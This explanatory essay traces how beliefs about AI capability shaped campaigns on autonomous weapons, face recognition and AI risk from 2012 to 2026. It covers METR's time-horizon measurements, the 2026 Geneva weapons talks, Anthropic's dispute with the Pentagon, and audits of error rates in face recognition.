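# How scepticism about AI progress shaped safety and ethics campaigns, and how those campaigns aged

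## How a belief about AI's abilities enters a campaign

Since about 2012, when artificial intelligence (AI) began a long period of rapid improvement, people have campaigned to ban some uses of it, to regulate others, and to slow or stop work on its most powerful forms. These campaigners often disagree about the technology itself. Some believe that AI works too badly to be trusted with decisions about people's lives. Others believe that it will soon work so well that nobody can control it. Still others believe that talk of all-powerful machines draws attention away from the harm that ordinary software does now. Each view is partly a factual belief about AI's abilities, which changed a great deal between 2012 and 2026.

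### Ethics campaigners and safety campaigners

AI ethics campaigners focus mainly on present harms, such as biased decisions, surveillance, bad working conditions and the concentration of power in a few companies. AI safety campaigners focus mainly on the risk that highly capable AI escapes human control or causes a catastrophe. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), both fields took formal shape from the mid-2010s, when organisations began to put AI systems to practical use. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the safety tradition to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would happen if machines far surpassed people, and the ethics tradition to critical theory and the social study of technology. When a system does harm, a safety researcher tends to suspect a badly specified goal,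 while an ethics researcher tends to look at the institution that uses the system and the old inequalities in its data.

The two literatures barely touch. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers. Injustice and facial recognition came up almost only in the ethics papers, catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks almost only in the safety papers. By their count 95.4% of the papers did not engage in substance with the other field. Only 59 tried to join the two sets of problems, and 32 set out to reject the other side's framing outright. (A language model did the sorting, and the researchers checked the rare categories by hand.)

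People are harder than papers to classify as safety or ethics. Roytburg and Miller searched for each field's keywords in 6,442 conference papers and found that 51% of authors with two or more papers had a mixed record, even though more than 80% of collaborations stayed inside one field. This is a generous test, since one mixed paper is enough to count. It also covers only researchers, while campaigns include lawyers, trade unionists, soldiers and clergy, many of whom would accept neither label. You also can't infer from the label what someone thinks AI can do. A campaigner against surveillance may fear cameras because they work, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list "AI capability deniers" among the caricatures that persist partly because each side is silent about the other.

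### From a belief to a demand

A capability assumption is a factual belief about what AI can do, or will soon do, that a campaign uses to justify a demand. The belief supports the demand only when combined with a moral or legal premise.

Take an invented case. A county wants to replace its court interpreters with translation software, and a campaign forms to stop it. The campaign's leaflet argues as follows:

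1. The software garbles one sentence in twenty, and human interpreters garble one in two hundred.
2. Defendants have a right to follow what witnesses say against them.
3. So the county must keep its human interpreters.

Line 1 is the capability assumption, line 2 the legal premise and line 3 the demand. Suppose that five years later the software garbles one sentence in two thousand, while the interpreters are as good as they ever were. People's views on defendants' rights haven't changed, but the legal premise now favours the software. The campaign is worse off than if it had merely lost an argument, because the county's lawyers can quote its old leaflet as a reason to buy the software.

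A capability-independent argument is one whose conclusion holds whether AI works badly or well. The same campaign could have said that the state owes anyone on trial an interpreter who has sworn an oath and whom a judge can punish for breaking it. A judge cannot punish software, however well it translates, so better translation does not refute this argument. Such an argument is harder to win with, because people disagree about the worth of an oath, whereas a reporter can check an error rate in an afternoon. Progress also still affects how much weight the argument carries. A voter who hears that sworn interpreters now make ten times as many mistakes as the software may decide that the oath is not worth the extra errors.

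A middle course is to demand human interpreters until the software passes a test set by the court. If the software improves enough to pass, the demand is met and no one is embarrassed.

Software can be both ineffective and dangerous, as in the courtroom case, where bad translation hurts defendants because the county uses it anyway. Morris (2026), in *VET*, a framework for sorting public statements about AI, nonetheless sees a conflict when many critics describe AI as ineffective and also warn that institutions will adopt it too quickly. Her argument for a baseline is stronger. The fair comparison is with the people and procedures that the software would replace, which have errors and biases of their own, rather than with perfection.

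### Four uses of a capability belief

Campaigns since 2012 have mostly put capability beliefs to work in one of four ways.

The simplest claim is that AI cannot do the task. The courtroom leaflet is one example. Another is an early argument against autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack), that no machine could tell combatants from civilians as the law of war requires. Because such claims are concrete, anyone can test them, and they can go out of date.

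Another claim is that AI does not understand what it produces. Critics usually say this of large language models, neural networks that developers train to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. According to Morris, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in their 2025 book *The AI Con* that the fluent text of such systems gives an illusion of knowledge. No number of passed exams can refute the claim, since the critic can always reply that passing is not understanding. But to give a hospital or a school a reason to care when the answers are right, the critic has to add that a system without understanding will sooner or later fail where it matters. This is again a claim about what AI cannot do, and results can confirm or refute it.

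Another belief is that powerful AI is too far off to matter. Roytburg and Miller describe what they call the distraction argument, which holds that a focus on unlikely future disasters takes money, talent and attention from people whom AI systems are already harming. The argument rests on a factual assumption about capability, that the disasters are remote or improbable, and another about audiences, that worry about one danger crowds out worry about another. Morris cites a 2025 study by Hoes and Gilardi that counts against the second assumption. It found that stories of AI doom raised people's fear of extinction without lowering their concern about other AI risks.

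The last belief is that powerful AI is near, which campaigners have used to argue for preparing for it, regulating it, pausing it or prohibiting it. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks the strong form of this belief into three predictions: within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI; this will quickly produce superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work; and the world will change radically soon afterwards. AI progress undermines the other three beliefs, which hold that AI is weak or remote, but this one loses force with every uneventful year. Campaigners can avoid that by giving no dates, though this makes their message somewhat less urgent.

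### Doubts about the present, the pace and the limits

"Scepticism about AI" can mean believing that present systems are poor, that improvement will be slow, or that there is a limit machines will never pass. People can hold any one of these beliefs without the others, and critics who said only that a given system was unreliable in 2020 made no prediction about 2026. Morris's framework helps because it rates beliefs about how effective AI is now separately from beliefs about its trajectory, meaning how fast AI improves, how fast people adopt it and how fast its effects arrive.

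In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor grant that AI has made real progress but expect its effects to take decades, as those of electricity did. Their doubt is mainly about pace. The psychologist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks fed with ever more data and computing power will not reach general intelligence, and that systems with explicit logic and knowledge have better prospects. Bender and Hanna doubt that any computer could have the richness of human thought. Morris groups Marcus, Bender and Hanna under the heading "AI Denial", a loaded name that hides the difference between doubting one method and doubting that any method could work.

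Williams, himself sceptical that superintelligence is imminent, adds that the strongest sceptical arguments are about the speed and scale of change, not its direction. They give reasons to expect slower and more uneven change. If he is right, a person can reject every near-term forecast of superintelligence and still think governments should prepare for it.

### The record from 2012 to 2026

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network called AlexNet in an annual image-recognition contest. Its five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go, a board game that many experts had thought computers would not master for another decade. OpenAI's GPT-3, a large language model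 released in 2020, had 175 billion adjustable numbers and could often pick up a new task from a few written examples. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had a hundred million users within two months, according to Morris.

For later years the best-known yardstick comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then sets a model the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time the humans took:

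P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h, which METR calls the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which that chance is one half.

| METR's measurement | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
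| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | best public models | up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks |

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports the figures for the two Opus models, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the later one. The November figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. Between 2019 and early 2025, it was about seven months.

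METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single estimate in it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long humans take on the tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same tenfold increase can also be harder at longer horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

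METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that time horizons are measured on self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success, which most jobs lack. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its own horizon, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the projected task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI's models managed in real research work, and 41 times what Google's did. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard it sets for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Models also lag in judgment. When METR asked models to design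 new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), though the newest models had risen in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

AI made clear gains in 2026 on tasks where a machine can check the answer. AI agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor, now do software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Williams lists thousands of previously unknown security flaws that AI systems found in widely used software, and a computer-checked proof that solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In November a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a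 conjecture about prime numbers that had stood since 1859. AI has also begun to speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI helped with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached that conclusion.

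### Three tests of a campaign

With this record, a reader can check whether a campaign's claim stayed true, whether its alliance held together, and whether its audience kept believing it. The claim needs a date, because "AI cannot do this" may be true in one year and false three years later. Alliances come under strain because people sign the same demand for different reasons. If the translation software improves, people who joined the county's campaign over garbled testimony may leave, while those who joined over the oath will stay. To judge whether the audience still believes the campaign, a reader can look at whether legislators, journalists and the public still turn to the same people after a prediction has failed.

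The answers can differ, and none of them shows whether the campaigners were right about harm or got what they wanted. For example, the county's software might become excellent while its maker sells recordings of the hearings. The campaigners would then have been right to resist the purchase even though they were wrong about the software, and they might have won or lost the vote.

Forecasting AI progress was harder than it looks in hindsight, and even people who expected rapid progress misjudged the pace. On 14 January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By 5 March, when she was working at METR, she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, but it comes from harder tasks, so whether she was too cautious depends partly on which tasks are counted. A claim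 from 2015 or 2020 should be judged by what the evidence supported that year.

The choice of cases can also mislead. People repeat failed predictions because they failed, and they remember a letter with famous signatures longer than a local campaign that won a modest rule and disbanded. Morris points out that news and social media favour extreme and negative statements about AI, so careful claims with a date and a condition are the most likely to be missing from the record.

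## The campaign against autonomous weapons

The campaign against autonomous weapons started from a claim about what machines cannot do. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and a clinic at Harvard Law School called for a treaty to ban such weapons before any army had them. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sets out the legal case. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched soon afterwards, made that case its main message.

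### Machines and the law of war

The case depends on two rules. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the harm to civilians is likely to be excessive compared with the military gain. Human Rights Watch argued that both rules call for human judgement, that machines inherently lack it, and that weapons which choose their own targets would therefore be unlawful.

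A computer might be able to tell combatants from civilians when two armies fight in uniform. But in many recent wars the fighters wore no uniform and mixed with civilians, so soldiers had to identify them by their conduct, which often meant working out what a person intended. Human Rights Watch gave the example of a frightened mother who runs after her two children and yells at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier can recognise the mother's fear and the children's game, whereas a machine might register one person running towards it and two armed people, and open fire.

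Proportionality is harder still. An autonomous aircraft might find an enemy leader in a city, where cars come and go, a school bus may drive into the street, and the leader's military importance may change from one week to the next. Courts ask what a reasonable commander would have expected with the information at hand, and Human Rights Watch thought nobody could reduce such a judgement to an algorithm.

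The argument combines a claim about the technology of the day with a claim about all future technology. Sensors and software in 2012 were plainly too crude for the toy-gun case. Human Rights Watch also said that no technical fix would ever help, because understanding people's intentions requires having emotions. The case for a permanent ban depends on this stronger claim, which is easier to doubt. The law obliges a soldier not to shoot the mother, whether or not he sympathises with her. Software trained on thousands of examples to recognise children's games could obey that rule without feeling anything. Testing would have to establish whether it could do so reliably in smoke and against insurgents trying to fool it.

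Human Rights Watch did not think the weapons were far off, citing experts who expected full autonomy within 20 to 30 years and a British defence ministry estimate that autonomous swarms could be available in 2025. It feared that robotics would advance faster than artificial intelligence, so that armies would deploy the weapons before anyone knew whether a machine could exercise judgement. It also counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a human supervised it in name only. The operator of one American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells had half a second to overrule it.

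*Losing Humanity* also makes arguments that do not depend on how accurate the weapons are. Nobody can punish a robot, and it would be hard to convict its commander, programmer or manufacturer for what it did. A dictator could turn robots on his own people without fear of mutiny. Human Rights Watch even described a case in which the machine applies the law correctly. A child points a gun at it, and shooting the child may be lawful, but a soldier who thinks of his own children might look for an alternative to shooting. These arguments came after the legal one, which the campaign put first.

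### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, replied that robots might obey the law of war better than soldiers do. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that must approve an attack before the weapon can fire. As Human Rights Watch describes it, the governor first checks the attack against a list of prohibitions from the law of war and the army's rules of engagement, each with a yes-or-no answer. If the attack breaks any of them, the weapon holds fire. If it breaks none, the governor checks whether the weapon's orders require the attack. If they do, it estimates the chance of military success and the likely damage to civilians, and permits the attack only if that damage is as low as the military purpose allows.

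Arkin pointed out that a machine can take in more information than a soldier and process it faster. It feels no anger or fear, and because it doesn't need to protect itself, it can hold its fire when a soldier would shoot first. It could also monitor the conduct of the humans beside it. He admitted that it was too early to know whether the governor would work.

Arkin's governor would not save the mother and her children, because it applies rules to a description of the scene. If the sensors have already labelled the children as two armed fighters, the rules give the wrong answer. Arkin's more lasting contribution was to change the comparison from the calm, perceptive soldier in Human Rights Watch's example to soldiers who are exhausted, terrified or out for revenge. A machine could sometimes misread a frightened mother and still kill fewer civilians than the troops it replaced. Morris raises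 the same baseline problem about AI in general.

### The researchers who feared weapons that work

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, published an open letter in which AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The signatories believed armies could deploy such weapons within years, not decades. They feared an arms race, cheap mass production, and machines well suited to assassination or to killing members of one ethnic group.

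A weapon that can single out an ethnic group must be very good at telling people apart. The institute's later film *Slaughterbots* showed the same ability in small drones that recognise their victims' faces. The researchers and Human Rights Watch therefore wanted a ban for nearly opposite reasons, and they could support each other's demand without agreeing on what the machines would be able to do. But more accurate weapons would weaken Human Rights Watch's main argument and strengthen the researchers'.

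### The case for putting dignity first

The sharpest criticism of the distinction argument came from two supporters of a ban, Rosert and Sauer. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), they trace the argument's appeal to the campaigns that won treaties against anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 by showing that these weapons kill soldiers and civilians alike. Unlike landmines, however, autonomous weapons can get better at recognising civilians as their software improves.

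Rosert and Sauer agreed that the machines of 2019 could not distinguish, and they thought it unlikely that this would change. They still saw three costs in relying on the claim:

- Progress might make it false. Opponents of a ban were already saying so, and drew campaigners into long disputes about hypothetical software.
- It suggests that killing is acceptable as long as only combatants die.
- It may win only restrictions, because an army could promise to use the weapons on the high seas or in zones without civilians.

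Accuracy arguments against face recognition have the first of these weaknesses too.

Rosert and Sauer wanted to rest the case against autonomous weapons on human dignity. In their argument, treating people as objects violates their dignity, and a weapon that selects and kills a person by algorithm reduces that person to a data point in a process with no understanding of what it means to take a life. Combatants have dignity as well as civilians, so leaving the decision to a machine is wrong whoever dies and however accurate the machine is.

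One objection is that nobody agrees on what dignity means. Rosert and Sauer answer that "civilian", "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering" are vague too, and the law of war could not do without them. Another objection is that the proposal sets morality against law. They reply that the two are closely connected, but that moving straight to legal terms invites another legal dispute and hides what is wrong. A third objection is that the Geneva weapons talks deal with the law of war, where dignity counts for less. They answer that governments can take the matter to other forums, such as the UN General Assembly, and that the public's reaction is more visceral than legal. They cite polls in which 55% of Americans (2013) and 71% of Germans (2018) opposed handing such decisions to machines.

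A harder objection is that the dead are equally dead whether a person or a machine killed them. Rosert and Sauer give two answers. The first is that a death nobody decided on is arbitrary and denies the victim recognition as a human being. The second is that a society in which no soldier carries the burden of killing may become less committed to humanitarian norms. It is hard to apply the first answer without also condemning attacks that the law allows. A gunner who shells a hillside doesn't decide on each person who dies there, yet his attack is often lawful. If his decision to shell the hillside counts as deciding on those deaths, then a commander's decision to send an autonomous drone over it might count too. The second answer avoids this problem, but it is a prediction about how people will behave and could be wrong.

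The dignity argument also has a drawback that Rosert and Sauer hardly discuss. If machines one day killed far fewer civilians than soldiers do, a ban on grounds of dignity would lead to more civilian deaths. As with the sworn interpreter, the ban would become harder to defend as the gap grew.

### From banning robots to requiring human control

The hillside example shows that a campaign based on dignity has to say how much a human must decide. Article 36, a British disarmament group, proposed the phrase "meaningful human control". Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, advised the campaign to build its treaty around that idea. They found the campaign in a worse position than the successful ones against landmines and blinding lasers. A landmine is a recognisable object that tears off limbs, whereas autonomy is a function that an engineer can add to almost any weapon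 and an operator can switch on for part of a mission. It doesn't change how a drone looks from outside, and it causes no characteristic wound. The name "killer robots" got attention but made the subject sound like science fiction, which helped governments that called the talks premature.

A law that requires humans to stay in control does not have to define a killer robot. Rosert and Sauer note that the campaign had begun to adopt this approach in its 2019 paper on what a treaty should contain. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, asks for new international law to ensure "human control over force". Its website also has a section on "digital dehumanisation", the idea that technology reduces the value of human beings.

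The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which watches over the Geneva Conventions, uses similar language. In August 2026 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line", the targeting of people by machines (The Brussels Times, *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Georgia Hinds, an ICRC lawyer, made the dignity argument when she said of the ethical problem, "That's not something that you can fix with better technology" (NPR, *Killer robots*, 2026). Hinds also objected that nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law.

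The campaign still rightly warns of danger to civilians, because civilians are dying, but its main demand no longer depends on predicting what software will be able to do. The remaining difficulty is defining "meaningful" human control. A person who has half a second to cancel an attack has only nominal control, as Human Rights Watch observed in 2012.

### What the weapons do in current wars

Whether autonomous weapons are already in use depends on the definition. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radar and dives into it without a human order, predates the campaign. Human Rights Watch called it a precursor, while Rosert and Sauer count it as fully autonomous. But the Harpy attacks equipment, so it doesn't have to judge whether people are a threat, as in the example of the mother and her children.

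There is less evidence about machines that choose human targets. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that drones able to strike on their own have been used in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread. NPR reports that semi-autonomous drones, still controlled remotely by humans, are killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. If the activists are right, the researchers of 2015 judged the timing better than the experts Human Rights Watch had cited, whose 20-to-30-year forecast would end between 2032 and 2042.

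None of this shows whether machines are better or worse than people at telling civilians from combatants. By the UN's count, drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, but the figure covers drones that people steer, and an operator may hit a market deliberately. A fair test would put soldiers and machines in the same situations and count how often each fired on civilians, but no army is known to have published one.

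There is a little more evidence on software that recommends targets to human officers. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants. His sources, Israeli intelligence officers, said that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The army denied that it used a machine to identify terrorists and said that analysts checked each target independently. Even if the 10% figure is right, there is no comparable figure for officers working without the software. Because a human approved every strike, the report supports the campaign's worry about human control more than its old claim about machines' ability to tell combatants from civilians.

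Rosert and Sauer feared that AI progress might refute the 2012 claim. It has not done so, but the wars have not confirmed the claim either.

### Geneva, November 2026

Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of arms. Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for a treaty. At the convention's review conference in Geneva, from 16 to 21 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published its own count of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news service, describes the 98 more cautiously as "supporting or open to" such an instrument. The United States, Russia and Israel were against, according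 to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

The convention's members decide by consensus, which gives each of them a veto. Løvold (2026), who writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, describes the final night of negotiations in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Russia had held up the agenda on the Monday, and by Thursday evening states had put the main parts of the proposal in square brackets to mark disagreement. Supporters then gave up one phrase after another. A "protocol", the convention's word for a binding annex, became "an instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. Under the draft at about two on Saturday morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, states had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed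 the prohibitions and restrictions.

The result is a two-year mandate for an expert group to draft a text by 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it is binding. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the Swiss foreign ministry welcomed a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". On 24 November, Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of war beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

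The consensus rule explains most of this outcome. In the landmine negotiations, a two-thirds majority could carry a decision. If all 98 states belong to the convention and would have voted for a treaty, they make up 77% of its members, which would have been enough under that rule. A better argument would not have removed Russia's veto. The campaign and its allies had already spent years talking about dignity and control, and Løvold writes that the Russian delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept any negotiations.

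But the consensus rule does not always prevent a ban. In 1995 the same convention's members prohibited blinding lasers before armies had brought them into general use. That ban protected soldiers, so a campaign can win without an argument about civilians. Rosert and Sauer stress how easily people could imagine the injury. The United States and the Soviet Union had also agreed in 1989 to avoid using such lasers against each other. In 2026, however, the big military powers wanted to keep autonomous weapons, and the rule let them block measures they opposed.

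The choice of argument may have made a small difference. Jurist reports Russia's position that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. The distinction argument makes that reply easy, because if the weapons already break existing law, a government can ask why anyone needs a new treaty. Campaigners who argue from dignity or control claim instead that existing law leaves something out.

Support has grown since 2020, when Rosert and Sauer counted 30 member states behind the campaign's call for a ban. But backing a ban is a stricter test than being open to a binding instrument, and drones have since visibly changed warfare, so nobody can say how much of the growth came from the new message.

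Supporters could now leave the convention, as the landmine campaigners did. Rosert and Sauer advised against this in 2020, when few influential states backed the campaign. They proposed that members instead contest the consensus rule, which the convention does not strictly require. Leaving looks more promising with 98 states than with 30. But China, India and Russia stayed out of the landmine negotiations, and a treaty without the main producers of autonomous weapons would have to rely on stigma alone to influence them.

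### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While the campaign was moving away from arguments about accuracy, Anthropic, a leading AI developer, made one. In early 2026 the company, which supplied Claude to the US military, asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use the model for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects very fast progress. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that January, he wrote that AI smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields could be one or two years away. Yet in a statement on 26 February he said that today's best models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that without proper oversight such weapons could not match the judgement of trained troops. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical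 to national defence, and said that Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable.

Amodei's view of mach ­ine judgement was close to that of Human Rights Watch in 2012, but his conclusion was much narrower. Human Rights Watch wanted a permanent ban, so it had to argue that machines would never be good enough, while Amodei only had to argue that they were not good enough yet. If the models later passed a fair test, a supplier that kept its word would have to reconsider its refusal, whereas the ICRC's red line would still apply.

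The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and the legal fight that followed was about issues other than reliability. In August a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

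Amodei objected to mass surveillance for a different reason. He was concerned that powerful AI could assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. He did not say that Claude would do this badly, and better models would make his objection stronger.

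## Campaigns against face recognition and predictive scoring

Amodei objected to surveillance that would work too well. Most campaigns against police face recognition started from the opposite complaint, that the software misidentified people, especially those who were Black or female. In the same years, other campaigners attacked the scores that courts, police forces and welfare offices use to predict who will commit a crime or neglect a child, also on the grounds that they did not work. Face recognition has since improved greatly, but the scores have hardly improved.

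### Gender Shades

The best-known evidence against face software comes from *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. In two existing test collections, 80% or more of the people had lighter skin, so they built a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist graded the skin type of each face. Overall, the programs were right 87.9% to 93.7% of the time, but these averages hid large differences between groups.

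| Company | Error, darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error, lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Gap between worst and best group, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 0.0% | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.8% | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 0.3% | 16.7 points |

Picture quality did not explain the gap. The South African portraits were of consistent quality, yet every one that Microsoft's program got wrong showed a darker-skinned woman.

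The last column comes from *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), which repeated the test after all three companies had released new versions and added two companies that the first audit had left out, Amazon and Kairos. Amazon's program was wrong about 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's about 22.5%, while neither was wrong about any lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini concluded that publicly naming a company made it fix its product. That is plausible, but nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so there is no way to tell how much they had improved without being named.

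Campaigns for more accurate face recognition had side effects. To make its software fairer, IBM built a new collection of faces from Flickr photographs whose owners had never agreed to this use. Companies could also report better scores without improving their products. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while auditors measured 17%, because IBM counted only the cases in which its program was at least 99% confident.

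Guessing a person's sex is also a different task from finding a suspect in a database, and Buolamwini and Gebru did not test whether the second task showed the same gap. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of 189 programs. When comparing two photographs to decide whether they showed the same person, many programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. The gap varied greatly between programs, and some from Asian developers had none for Asian faces, which suggests that training data were part of the cause.

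In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and later extended the pause indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until Congress regulated the technology. Civil rights groups had been citing the audits in letters to companies and regulators for two years, but it took three weeks of protest to get these promises. The promises didn't bind specialist suppliers such as NEC and Idemia, which kept selling. The Verge reported that by 2023 IBM itself had a contract to build a biometrics platform with face matching for the British Home Office.

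### What "98% wrong" meant

The British campaign got its own error figure from Big Brother Watch's *The Lawless Growth of Facial Recognition in UK policing* (2018), which used freedom of information requests to examine police use of live cameras that compared every face in a crowd with a watchlist. London's Metropolitan Police had wrongly flagged 102 people and correctly flagged two, so 98% of its matches were wrong. In South Wales, 2,451 of 2,685 matches were wrong, according to IAPP's *Investigation finds high level of inaccuracy from police use of facial recognition*, and officers had stopped 31 innocent people and asked them to prove their identity.

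The Washington Times (2018) reported that Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, called the technology "almost entirely inaccurate" and said it "must be dropped". The Metropolitan Police replied that it did not count the system's mistaken alerts as false matches, because officers checked each one before acting.

The 98% is a share of alerts. Police usually quote false alerts as a share of all the faces scanned, which gives a far smaller number from the same events. The two figures are connected:

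share of alerts that are wrong = (1 − w)f / [(1 − w)f + wd]

Here w is the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, d is the chance that the system flags someone on it, and f is the chance that it flags someone who is not. When very few passers-by are on the list, false alerts can outnumber correct ones even if f is tiny.

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports measurements of f and d from a test by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. In summer 2022 the laboratory sent volunteers through the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff, then replayed the footage against watchlists that contained their faces. NEC's software recognised 89% of the volunteers. With 10,000 faces on the watchlist, it gave a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000. An earlier version had recognised 72% and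 given a false alert for one in 1,000, with a shorter watchlist. The Metropolitan Police has since had a much lower rate of false alerts in the street. Between September 2024 and September 2025 it scanned more than three million faces and had ten false alerts, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*.

Suppose a million people walk past a camera and 100 of them are on the watchlist. The last row is based on the assumption that the software still recognises 89% of those 100.

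| False alert rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (earlier version) | 72 | 1,000 | 93% |
| 1 in 6,000 (2022 test) | 89 | 167 | 65% |
| 1 in 300,000 (London, 2024–25) | 89 | 3 | 4% |

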